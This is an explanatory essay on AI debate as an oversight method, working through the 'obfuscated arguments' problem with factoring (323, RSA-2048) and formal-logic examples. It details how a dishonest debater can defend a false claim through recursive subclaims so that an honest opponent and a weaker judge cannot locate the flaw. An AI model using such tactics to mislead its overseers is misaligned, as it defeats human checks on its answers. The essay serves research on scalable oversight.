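# Why a dishonest debater need not know where its own argument's flaw lies

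## How a recursive debate is supposed to expose a false claim

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge who knows far less than either decides which one won. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount, so over many debates both systems drift towards whatever kind of argument wins. The hope is that honest argument wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

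Debate is meant to solve a problem that also arises with human experts. In *Writeup*, an account of their research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine hiring a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has an incentive to be lazy or wrong in ways a layperson will not notice. An AI system that learns from people's ratings is in the same position once its work gets too hard for the raters to judge. Debate adds a second expert, who is paid for pointing out what is wrong with the first one's answer. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good but can let two copies of the program play the game to its end and count the score.

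The proposal depends on the 2018 paper's explicit claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as a question to be tested by experiment in each setting. A model trained to predict human verdicts can sometimes replace the human judge. But the choice of judge may matter a good deal, given the main result stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

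### From a claim down to a leaf

In the 2018 paper's running example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge favours Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second debater answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

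When the OpenAI team had people debate in free text like this, the dishonest debater (the one arguing for an answer it knows or believes to be wrong) could often dodge questions and steer the talk away from the weak parts of its case. The team responded by writing the narrowing-down into the rules. In a recursive debate, a debater has to support its claim with a few smaller claims, or subclaims. The opponent picks one subclaim to dispute, and the next round is about that subclaim and nothing else. Its defender divides it in turn, the opponent again picks a piece, and so on until a piece is small enough for the judge to check. That last piece is a leaf. The number of rounds of splitting above it is its depth, and whoever wins at the leaf wins the whole debate. (The rules of Barnes and colleagues are more symmetrical than this. Both debaters build an argument and both attack, with 250 characters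 for each argument. The logic is the same.)

In the holiday debate, the second debater might claim that Bali is the right choice and give three explicit subclaims: it will be warm, the flights fit the budget and the passport will arrive in time. The first debater disputes the passport subclaim. Weather and flights then drop out of the debate, and the second debater has to divide the disputed subclaim into three more: the passport office offers an expedited service, the service takes two weeks, and the trip is three weeks away. The first debater disputes the two weeks, which the judge can check by looking up the office's current processing time. If it is four weeks, the case for Bali fails without the judge having to compare air fares.

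Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example closer to the work AI systems do now. One system submits a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step in the trace, a call to an outside library, saying the library does not behave that way. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version. A person can check the version number in a minute without reading the program.

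### Why one path could be enough

A small arithmetical example, which Barnes and colleagues use to illustrate their rules, shows how a judge could expose a false claim at the top by checking only one leaf. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20. The honest debater gives the correct answer, eight. The dishonest debater has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to nine. Suppose it says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second figure is right (11, 13, 17, 19), so the first must be wrong, and the honest debater disputes it. The dishonest debater then has to split the five in the same way. It says three up to 5, which is true, and two from 6 to 10, which the honest debater disputes. The judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and finds only one prime, so the dishonest debater loses.

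Moving the error would not have helped the dishonest debater. If it had given the correct count for the first half, it would have needed a false count for the second.

The general argument repeats one step of logic. Suppose a claim follows whenever all of its subclaims are true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe this as the classic debate strategy in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. An argument of this kind is called a conjunctive argument, and it fails if even one subclaim is false. If the top claim is false, at least one of its subclaims must be false, and the honest debater picks a false one. That subclaim becomes the claim under dispute, and the same reasoning applies to its own subclaims. Every round therefore ends with a false claim under dispute, including the last, where the judge can see that it is false.

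A debater could try to defend a false claim with subclaims that are all true but do not imply it. The rules of Barnes and colleagues address this by letting the opponent dispute whether the subclaims imply the claim, as well as whether each one is true. A false subclaim and a step that does not follow both count as flaws.

The debate also has to protect true claims. If the top claim is true and the honest debater divides it only into true subclaims that imply it, a dishonest opponent has no false subclaim to pick. Whichever one it picks, the debate ends at a true leaf and the opponent loses. As long as the honest side plays well, the leaf is therefore true exactly when the original claim is.

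With two subclaims per round and a depth of 20, the full tree has 2²⁰ leaves, a little over a million, and the judge checks only one of them. Recursion could also reduce the debaters' work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that an AI system may reach an answer by a fairly short route that people cannot follow, while the version people can follow is too long for the system to write out. With recursion, the debaters would write only a small part of the long version.

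### What the opponent has to know

Exposing the false claim depends on the honest debater being able to identify and pick the false subclaim in every round. Knowing that the top claim is false is not enough. Suppose exactly one leaf in the tree with a million leaves is false. One wrong choice in any of the 20 rounds leads into a branch where everything is true, so the dishonest debater then defends the truth and wins. An honest debater that chose by tossing a coin would reach the false leaf about once in a million debates.

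In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Beth Barnes, who led the later work on debate with Paul Christiano, said that a judge who chose which part of an argument to examine would be guessing every time, and that the "magic" comes from using the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is. One of the team's rules illustrates this reliance on the debaters' knowledge. A debater who wants to choose the next subclaim has to give up a little of its score. An honest debater can do this several times because it knows that the path leads to a flaw and that finding it will win the points back. Without that knowledge, the honest debater could also expect to lose points by choosing.

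In the early demonstrations, the honest debater could easily see where the lie was. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal a single pixel. They played it informally and found it extremely difficult to lie. But both debaters can see the whole picture, so if a liar says that a green patch is grass when it is a cat's eye, the honest debater can see exactly where the lie is and which pixel to reveal. The game tests whether a debater who can see the flaw can show it to a judge who cannot, not whether the debater can find the flaw in the first place.

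The theoretical guarantee in the 2018 paper has the same gap, which the paper fills by assumption. Under its theorem, debate with optimal play gives the right answer for a very wide class of problems, even if the judge can do only quick computations. Optimal play is the demanding condition, and the theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power to meet it. The paper's large example is again counting primes, this time among all numbers of up to *n* binary digits. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, the second says which half is wrong, and they keep halving until one number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract and test a single number for primality.

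The second debater's job is much harder. To say which half is wrong, it needs the true count for one of the halves, and the best method the paper cites takes somewhat more than 2^(*n*/2) steps. For *n* = 200 that is over 10³⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second. Even if somebody gave this debater the correct total, it would know that its opponent's total was false but still not know which half to dispute.

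A debater with unlimited computing power can work out the truth of every subclaim, so whenever it knows that a claim is false, it can also find where the argument for it fails. A real debater may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the flaw, because it may have reached that knowledge by a short route that doesn't involve the steps of the opponent's argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes a similar criticism of the original framework, which has limited use because it assumes that the honest side can simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues had themselves called their complexity results only analogies, and did not expect practical systems to reach the level those results assume.

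### The finding of 2020

*Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, explains that the OpenAI team had hoped debate would work even for debaters with limited abilities. They had hoped that a capable system might have clever ways of representing a problem, which might guide it to the right part of a huge argument without its having to go through the whole. They came to think this too optimistic. In their project, people played the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions, and the team changed the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked. These changes dealt with evasion and ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could still often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and the team had no fix for this.

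Barnes and Christiano point out, as does Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, that theorists already knew something like this was possible. The project added evidence that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation, in a form that looked much like honest argument. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment.

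Barnes and Christiano gave the tactic the name "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, and the argument has these properties:

- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the whole of it invalid.
- It is so large that nobody is likely to hit on a flaw by going through it in any simple way.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The best the honest debater can do is to say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

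Barnes and Christiano also require that an honest debater with a correct argument be unable to convince the judge that its opponent would have found any flaw by now. Such reasoning can work for short proofs. If a competent opponent cannot fault any line of a ten-line proof, the proof is probably fine. But the claim that the opponent would have found a flaw may be untrue, because the honest argument is also too long for anyone to search. The honest debater may not know whether the claim is true. Or it may know from an intuition built up over many similar problems, but have no way to turn that intuition into steps that the judge can check.

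## The factoring example: splitting the range where a factor could lie

Factoring shows how a debater can be certain that an argument has a flaw without knowing where it is. A quick calculation can prove that a number has factors without finding any of them. Barnes and Christiano used this fact in their first illustration of an obfuscated argument, which involves a 617-digit number. The same argument works on 323, which is small enough to check by hand.

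### Proving that a factor exists without finding it

A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, while a composite number has others. You can show that a number *N* is composite by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides it, but this takes far too long for a large *N*. A much quicker way uses Fermat's little theorem. If *N* is prime and *x* is any whole number from 1 to *N* − 1, then dividing *x*^(*N*−1) by *N* leaves a remainder of 1. Mathematicians write this as *x*^(*N*−1) mod *N* = 1, where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*.

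The reason is easiest to see with a small prime. Take *N* = 7 and *x* = 2. Doubling each number from 1 to 6 gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Dividing these by 7 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 6, 1, 3 and 5, which are the original six numbers in a different order. So doubling all six numbers multiplies their product by 2⁶ but doesn't change the product's remainder. Because 7 is prime, it shares no factor with 1 × 2 × … × 6, so we can cancel that product, which leaves 2⁶ mod 7 = 1 (64 = 9 × 7 + 1).

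The theorem doubles as a test: if the remainder is anything other than 1, *N* cannot be prime. For *N* = 323 and *x* = 2, the number to divide is 2³²², which has 97 digits, but nobody has to write it out. It is enough to start with 2 and square repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 323 each time:

4, 16, 256, 290, 120, 188, 137, 35

These are the remainders of 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on up to 2²⁵⁶. Since 322 = 256 + 64 + 2, the last step is to multiply 35, 188 and 4 and take the remainder, which is 157. A prime would have given 1, so 323 is composite.

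That took ten multiplications, none of which used a divisor of 323, and 157 shares no factor with 323 either. The proof works indirectly, by showing that 323 lacks a property that every prime has. The method stays fast as numbers grow, because the number of squarings depends only on how many digits *N* has. A number with 2,048 binary digits needs about 2,000 squarings, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second.

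A remainder of 1 is weaker evidence, because composite numbers can also produce it. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, yet 2³⁴⁰ mod 341 = 1. *Primality Testing* (Valiant and Wootters, 2026) explains that some composite numbers pass for every *x* that shares no factor with them. The smallest of these Carmichael numbers is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. In practice people therefore use the Miller–Rabin test, which does the same calculation but also checks the remainders along the way. If *N* is prime, 1 and *N* − 1 are the only positive numbers below *N* whose squares leave a remainder of 1. The calculation for 561 with *x* = 2 passes through 67, and 67² is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 cannot be prime.

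The Miller–Rabin test picks *x* at random, and each pick fails to detect a composite number with probability at most one half. After 20 independent picks, the chance of missing a composite is below one in a million. The test never reports a prime as composite, so a debater who gets the answer "composite" can be certain of it.

The test sometimes reveals a factor, as it does for 561, because 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with 561. For a product of two large random primes, however, the test almost always ends as it did for 323, with a final remainder other than 1 and no factor found.

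### The argument that 323 is prime

Suppose two debaters argue over whether 323 is prime. As with a number of several hundred digits, they can run the test but cannot search for divisors. They know that if 323 is composite, it is the product of exactly two primes.

The honest debater claims that 323 is composite and presents the ten multiplications and the proof of Fermat's theorem. The judge can check any line, for instance that 120² = 14,400 leaves a remainder of 188 when divided by 323. The dishonest debater claims that 323 is prime, arguing that no number from 2 to 17 divides it. The argument can stop at 17 because two factors of 18 or more would multiply to at least 324.

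To support this, the dishonest debater offers two subclaims, that no number from 2 to 9 divides 323 and that no number from 10 to 17 does. If both are true, the claim about 2 to 17 follows, so the step itself is valid. Both debaters have seen the remainder of 157, so they know that one of the subclaims is false, but neither knows which one.

The honest debater has to dispute one of them anyway. The table follows the debate down the one path that leads to the flaw. The last column gives the probability both debaters assign to the disputed claim being false, if they consider all 16 numbers equally likely to be the divisor.

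| Round | Disputed claim: no divisor | Subclaims offered: no divisor | Probability that the disputed claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | from 2 to 17 | from 2 to 9; from 10 to 17 | 1 |
| 2 | from 10 to 17 | from 10 to 13; from 14 to 17 | 1/2 |
| 3 | from 14 to 17 | from 14 to 15; from 16 to 17 | 1/4 |
| 4 | from 16 to 17 | 16; 17 | 1/8 |
| Leaf | 17 | none; the judge divides | 1/16 |

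At the start, the honest debater is certain that its opponent is wrong, but it loses that certainty with its first choice. It picks "no divisor from 10 to 17", which, as far as it knows, has an even chance of being false. The dishonest debater splits this into 10 to 13 and 14 to 17, and as far as the honest debater can tell, each subclaim has a one in four chance of being false. It picks 14 to 17. When the dishonest debater splits that range too, the chance for each subclaim is one in eight, and the honest debater picks 16 to 17. In the fourth round it chooses between 16 and 17, each with a one in 16 chance of being the divisor. It picks 17, the judge finds that 323 ÷ 17 is exactly 19, and the dishonest debater loses.

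The dishonest debater never knows more than its opponent. It never has to decide where to put the false subclaim, because it splits whatever range is under dispute and asserts that neither part contains a divisor. When the debate reaches the number 17, the dishonest debater has good reason to expect its claim to be true, since it would be true for 15 of the 16 numbers.

The claim the debate ends on is usually true. Suppose the honest debater disputes "no divisor from 2 to 9" in the first round, which leads into a branch with no flaw. The debate might then narrow to 6 to 9, then 6 to 7, then 7. The judge calculates that 323 = 46 × 7 + 1, so 7 is not a divisor and the dishonest debater wins. The honest debater has learned only that 7 is not a factor. Of the 16 leaves, only "17 does not divide 323" is false, and an honest debater that guesses in all four rounds reaches it in one debate out of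 16 on average.

In the earlier debate about counting primes, the honest debater could count the primes in each half of the range and see which figure was wrong. Here, the equivalent check would be finding the factor. Each correct choice halves the range where the factor can lie, so four correct choices lead to 17. A debater that could always choose correctly could factor any number by holding this kind of debate with itself.

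### The version for RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano chose RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. The company produced it by multiplying two primes on a computer with no network connection, then destroyed the hard drive so that no record of the primes would remain. Nobody has published the factors.

The debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which reports that the number is composite. It then defends the test in two steps, arguing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. In the test on 323, Fermat's little theorem serves as the lemma.

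The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and offers two subclaims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than *X*.

The dishonest argument concludes that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. The honest debater can answer that at least one subclaim must be false, because the primality test is sound, but it cannot say which. If it could reliably tell, it could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano say in a footnote that *X*, the point where the range is split, should be chosen so that the debaters consider the two subclaims about equally likely to be true.

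In her interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave a cruder version, in which a debater says that RSA-2048 has no factors because its opponent cannot name any. Filan pointed out that there are efficient ways to test whether a number is prime, and Barnes agreed. Splitting the range at *X* is a better tactic because the dishonest debater gives an actual argument, each part of which can be disputed, instead of relying on its opponent's failure to name a factor.

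The split at *X* nevertheless leaves the honest debater a way out in the first round, as a short calculation shows. Write *N* for RSA-2048, *p* for its smaller prime factor and *q* for its larger one. Since *p* × *q* = *N*, the smaller prime must be below √*N* and the larger one above it. (If they were equal, *N* would be a perfect square, which is easy to check.) There are two cases:

- If *X* is at most √*N*, then *q* is greater than *X*, so "no prime factor greater than *X*" is false.
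- If *X* is greater than √*N*, then *p* is less than *X*, so "no prime factor less than *X*" is false.

The honest debater can therefore identify a false subclaim for any *X* by calculating a square root. The same holds for 323, whose square root is about 17.97. If the dishonest debater cuts at 12, which is below the square root, there must be a prime factor above 12, in this case 19. If it cuts at 18, which is above the square root, there must be one below 18, in this case 17.

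The rule for choosing *X* doesn't help. For any *X* up to √*N*, the probability that no prime factor is greater than *X* is zero, while the probability that none is less than *X* starts at one and falls to zero as *X* approaches √*N*. Beyond √*N*, the second probability stays at zero and the first rises to one. The two subclaims are equally likely to be true only at √*N*, where both are certainly false, so the honest debater cannot choose wrongly.

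This calculation depends on knowing that RSA-2048 has exactly two prime factors, a fact RSA Laboratories made public. A debater that had only the result of the primality test would know less, because a composite number with three or more prime factors can have all of them below its square root. For example, 30 is 2 × 3 × 5, and √30 is about 5.5.

The flaw in the example sets the dishonest debater back by only one round, after which the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano had in mind begins. Suppose the dishonest debater cuts at √*N*, and the honest debater disputes "no prime factor less than √*N*". The dishonest debater now has to split this range at some smaller number *Y*, claiming that there is no prime factor below *Y* and none from *Y* to √*N*. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, because *p* is the only prime factor in the range, but the debaters can no longer tell which one from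 the square root.

To repair the example, the dishonest debater can begin with that range and claim that *N* has no divisor from 2 to √*N*. This is enough to make *N* prime, since every composite number has a divisor there. It is also what the argument about 323 does by stopping at 17. The number *X* then splits the range up to √*N*, with *p* on one side or the other. (Barnes and Christiano offered the example only as a simplified illustration, so their wider argument does not depend on the details.)

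### Where to cut the range

Even after this repair, the dishonest debater must choose *X* so that the factor is equally likely to be on either side, given everything the honest debater knows. The midpoint between 2 and √*N* may not do this, because two equally long ranges can have very different probabilities of containing the factor.

The tree for 323 already has this weakness. An honest debater that remembers some school arithmetic can see that 323 is odd, that its digits add up to 8 and that it ends in a 3, so no multiple of 2, 3 or 5 can divide it. Only 7, 11, 13 and 17 remain. Three of these are in the range from 10 to 17, so that range is the better choice in the first round. The honest debater would not have to guess between 16 and 17. Against this opponent, the dishonest debater would do better to concede the 12 numbers already ruled out and cut between 11 and 13. One more cut would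 then leave a single number, so the debate would last two rounds instead of four and the honest debater would have a one in four chance.

The effect is larger for RSA-2048. Suppose both of its primes have 1,024 binary digits, as expected if RSA Laboratories chose two primes of equal length. The smallest number of that length is 2¹⁰²³, so *p* is at least that big. But √*N* is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so the midpoint between 2 and √*N* is below 2¹⁰²³. The lower half therefore contains no factor, and both debaters know it. If the dishonest debater cuts at the midpoint, the honest debater disputes the upper half without risk of being wrong.

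The debaters can narrow the range further. RSA-2048 is about 0.780 × 2²⁰⁴⁸. The larger prime is below 2¹⁰²⁴, so the smaller one, *p*, must be above 0.780 × 2¹⁰²⁴. The square root of RSA-2048 is about 0.883 × 2¹⁰²⁴, so *p* lies in the top 12 per cent of the range from 2 to √*N*. If the debaters repeatedly halved that full range, the first three cuts would fall 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent of the way up. All three are below the smallest possible value of *p*, so the honest debater could answer those rounds correctly without knowing *p*.

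A suitable *X* would be near the middle of that top 12 per cent, at about 0.83 × 2¹⁰²⁴. According to Valiant and Wootters, the probability that a random whole number below *n* is prime is roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of *n*. For numbers of this size, that is about one in 710, and it barely changes across the narrow range. Neither debater has a reason to prefer either side, so halving the numbers now does roughly halve the probability. Narrowing the range to a single number takes about 1,020 more rounds, and the honest debater would have to guess correctly in every one.

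### Cutting into many intervals

The dishonest debater can offer more than two subclaims per round. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version of the example, the dishonest debater cuts the numbers from 1 to *N* into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the honest debater disputes one interval, the dishonest debater cuts it into the same number of smaller intervals, and so on. As before, the honest debater could reliably pick the right interval only by finding a factor.

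Because *N* has two prime factors, at most two of the first-round intervals can contain one. (The trivial divisors 1 and *N* do not count.) For *N* = 323, cutting the range into 19 intervals of 17 numbers puts the factor 17 in the first interval and the factor 19 in the second, so two subclaims are false and the other 17 are true. Cutting it into 17 intervals of 19 numbers puts both factors in the first interval, so only one subclaim is false.

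More intervals make each subclaim more plausible from the start. With two subclaims and one hidden factor, each is as likely to be false as true. With 100 intervals and at most two false subclaims, a subclaim has on average at most a 2 per cent chance of being false. More intervals also shorten the debate. If the dishonest debater splits the range from 2 to 17 into four, and then splits the chosen part into four again, it reaches a single number in two rounds, whereas halving would take four. The honest debater's chance of guessing its way to 17 is still 1/4 × 1/4, or one in 16.

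The dishonest debater still has to choose the intervals carefully. For RSA-2048, dividing the numbers from 1 to *N* into equal intervals would be useless. Even with a billion intervals, each would be more than 10⁶⁰⁷ numbers long. A prime with 1,024 binary digits is smaller than 2 × 10³⁰⁸, so both primes would be in the first interval, and the honest debater would know exactly which subclaim to dispute. The dishonest debater has to divide the range where *p* could be, between 0.780 × 2¹⁰²⁴ and √*N*. If it divides that range into 100 intervals that are equally likely to contain *p*, exactly one subclaim is false, and the honest debater has a one in 100 chance of choosing it.

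## Why not knowing the flaw is enough for the dishonest debater

In the factoring debate, both debaters know that some subclaim is false, but neither knows which. People are often in this position. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer cannot be sure where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

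### Knowing that a subclaim is false and knowing which one

Suppose an argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and nobody knows which. Each subclaim then has a 99 per cent chance of being true, yet the chance that all 100 are true is zero. If the subclaims were independent, the same 99 per cent figures would give a 37 per cent chance that all of them were true. The debaters are certain that the argument fails, but that certainty is apparent only when somebody considers all the subclaims together. A recursive debate loses it by keeping one subclaim per round and dropping the rest.

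Barnes and Christiano have a rule that at least lets the honest debater state what it knows. When a debater gives a probability for one of its opponent's subclaims, it assumes that the opponent's earlier subclaims are true. If the subclaims are "no factor below *X*" and "no factor above *X*", the honest debater can give 50 per cent for the first and then, assuming the first is true, zero for the second. Giving each 50 per cent separately would not show that they can't both be true. But the honest debater still has to choose which subclaim to dispute, and the rule doesn't help with that.

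Complexity theorists study the same gap between knowing that an argument has a flaw and knowing where it is, but without debaters. *Towards a Unified Complexity Theory of Total Functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2017) defines a problem called Wrong Proof. The input is a small logical circuit that takes a line number of *n* binary digits and produces that line of a proof, so the proof has 2ⁿ lines. Two of the lines contradict each other. The rules of the proof system cannot lead to a contradiction, so at least one line must break them, and the task is to find such a line. With *n* = 100, there are over 10³⁰ lines to search. Anybody can check a single line quickly, because it lists the earlier lines it is supposed to follow from, but finding a wrong one is thought to be hard in general. Factoring can be turned into a Wrong Proof problem, so a fast way to find a wrong line could also be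 used to factor large numbers quickly.

Finding the flaw is hard because the proof is long. In the version of Wrong Proof in *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026), the whole proof is written out, so the flaw is easy to find by checking the steps one by one. A dishonest debater therefore needs an argument too large for anyone to read in full, which recursive debate allows.

### What the dishonest debater needs

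In each round the dishonest debater needs subclaims with three properties:

- Together they imply the disputed claim. Otherwise the honest debater can dispute that step.
- Neither debater can settle whether any one of them is true.
- As far as both debaters can tell, each is about equally likely to be the false one.

A dishonest debater can divide a claim into subclaims and defend one of them without knowing which is false. Only the opponent has to choose between the subclaims, so only the opponent needs to know where the flaw is.

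The dishonest debater usually wins even if the honest debater guesses better than chance. Suppose the honest debater picks the false subclaim 60 per cent of the time. Over 20 rounds, it reaches the false leaf in about one debate in 27,000. That is much better than the one in a million it would get by tossing a coin, but it still loses nearly every time. Even if it picks correctly 90 per cent of the time, it reaches the false leaf in only about one debate in eight.

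A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that spreading the chance of error over many leaves happens to be easy with primes but may often be hard, and that people may be able to tell when it is hard. According to a reply, primes are unusual because the gap between knowing nothing and finding a factor is very wide. A debater that has done half the work of factoring a number may have no better idea of what the factor is than when it started.

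The dishonest debater only needs a draw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force one. Barnes told Filan that the OpenAI team worried about draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in a draw is unusable. If a false answer reliably earns the same reward as a true one, training doesn't favor true answers.

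### The formal-logic example

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a dishonest debater can divide a false claim F without knowing which part contains the flaw. The debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true and offers two subclaims, A and A ⇒ F.

A ⇒ F means "if A, then F". In formal logic, it is false when A is true and F is false, and true in every other case, even if A and F are unrelated. Both debaters know that F is false, so A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. Exactly one of the subclaims is therefore false, and the honest debater can tell which only if it knows whether A is true.

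A can be about anything. Suppose F is "323 is prime" and A is "the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1". Nobody knows a feasible way to compute that digit. The subclaims are then "the digit is 1" and "if the digit is 1, then 323 is prime". The argument is ridiculous, but its conclusion follows from the subclaims, and neither debater can say which subclaim is false.

If the honest debater disputes A, the dishonest debater chooses another statement B with an even chance of being true and offers the subclaims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If the honest debater disputes A ⇒ F, the dishonest debater does the same with a statement C, offering C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). In both cases, the disputed claim follows from the two subclaims, because if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. The table shows when each of the four possible leaves is true, given that F is false.

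| A | B | C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true or false | true | true | true | false | true | 1/4 |
| true | true or false | false | true | true | true | false | 1/4 |
| false | true | true or false | false | true | true | true | 1/4 |
| false | false | true or false | true | false | true | true | 1/4 |

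Each row has exactly one false leaf. If A is true, both leaves that support A are true, because "if …, then A" cannot be false when A is true. The false leaf is then under A ⇒ F, and whether C is true determines which one it is. If A is false, A ⇒ F and both of its leaves are true, and whether B is true determines which leaf under A is false. The probabilities of 1/4 assume that A, B and C are independent.

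The dishonest debater divides all the ways A could fail according to whether B is true. B ⇒ A rules out the case where A is false and B is true. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is equivalent to "A or B", so it rules out the case where both are false. Cutting a range of numbers at *X* divides the possible locations of a factor in the same way.

The dishonest debater can repeat this with any claim and any new statement. A true claim divides into two true subclaims, and a false claim divides into one true and one false. A false claim divided to depth *d* therefore has 2^*d* leaves, exactly one of which is false, and each leaf has a 1/2^*d* probability of being the false one. At depth 20, that probability is less than one in a million.

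In a debate of 20 rounds, the dishonest debater can do this with 20 statements rather than a million, because it only has to extend the branch under dispute. It could use the same 20 on every branch, for instance by letting B and C be the same statement. The position of the false leaf would then depend on all 20, so the honest debater would have to settle every one of them to be sure of reaching it.

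### Why the subclaim is B ⇒ A and not B

A more natural way to defend A would be to claim B and B ⇒ A. This argument is also valid, but it can introduce a second flaw. If A is true and B is false, the original argument already has a flaw under A ⇒ F, and the false subclaim B adds another.

The plain B is also an easy target for the honest debater, because it has an even chance of being false however deep in the tree it appears. If the judge can check such statements, the honest debater can wait until the last round, dispute the plain B there and win half of its debates, so the extra rounds don't help the dishonest debater.

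The subclaim B ⇒ A is true whenever A is true, so it never adds a flaw to a branch that had none. It is false only if B is true and A is false, which has a probability of 1/4, and this probability halves with every further round. (In a footnote, Barnes and Christiano write the same subclaim as "not A implies not B", which is equivalent.) The plain A in the first round does no harm because the claim it supports, F, is certainly false, so there is no true claim for a second flaw to undermine.

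### Whether the judge can check the leaves

Each round of the logic example makes the disputed claim less likely to be false, but no easier to judge. After 20 rounds, the leaf contains all 20 statements chosen along its branch, nested inside one another. If these are about distant digits of π, neither the judge nor the debaters can check the leaf. The honest debater can trace the flaw to the leaf when the statements are easy to check, but then the judge can check them too.

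Each split of a range of numbers makes the resulting claims less likely to be false and easier to judge, until the judge only has to do one division. The honest debater fails because the factoring tree has too many leaves, even though each one is easy to judge. The same is true of the lines in Wrong Proof.

With the right statements, the logic example turns into the factoring example. In the debate about 323, A could say which half of the range from 2 to 17 contains the divisor, B and C could say which half of that half contains it, and so on. Four such statements single out one number. However many arrows the leaf has, it then amounts to a claim that this number doesn't divide 323, which the judge can check by dividing. If a debate has to end at a checkable leaf, the dishonest debater therefore needs uncertain statements whose answers together identify something the judge can check.

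### Why knowing the flaw would be a disadvantage

The dishonest debater does not need to know where the flaw is, and against an equally capable opponent it is better off not knowing. Suppose it has a method for finding the false subclaim. An opponent with the same abilities and information can use the same method, dispute the false subclaim in every round and win. The false arguments that survive are therefore those whose flaw neither debater can find. Training that rewards winning should favour these arguments, even if no debater tries to confuse anyone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings" because it arose without prompting in the OpenAI experiments.

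Debate is usually set up to make the two sides equal. Barnes told Filan that the debaters are copies of the same model and share activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to its output. The honest copy should therefore know what the dishonest copy plans to answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar assumption in their mathematics. They measure the debaters' computing power only relative to each other, and let one debater run the other's strategy as part of its own.

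Cross-examination, one of the OpenAI team's rules, shows how equality works against a debater that knows what it is hiding. In a debate about melting icebergs, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice plus an air bubble inside it, depending on which part of its argument was under attack. Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a saved copy of its opponent from an earlier round. The copy doesn't know which part is now under attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. The honest debater can ask it several times and show the judge any contradiction between the answers. If the copy always gives the same meaning, the honest debater can dispute the part of the argument that is false under that meaning.

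Cross-examination doesn't work on a debater that doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is. Any copy of the dishonest debater will say no when asked whether 323 has a divisor from 10 to 13, and will say the same for 14 to 17 and every other part of the range. Its answers are clear and never change to suit the branch under dispute. The honest debater knows its opponent's whole position and still cannot tell which answer is wrong.

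### When the dishonest debater has private information

A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* asked what happens if only one debater knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics. If they are similar models and the opponent can see the first debater's thoughts or context, the first debater should not be able to hide a flaw. If the first debater is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects it to find arguments that its opponent cannot defend against. Any such protocol therefore needs some guarantee that the opponent knows what the first debater knows.

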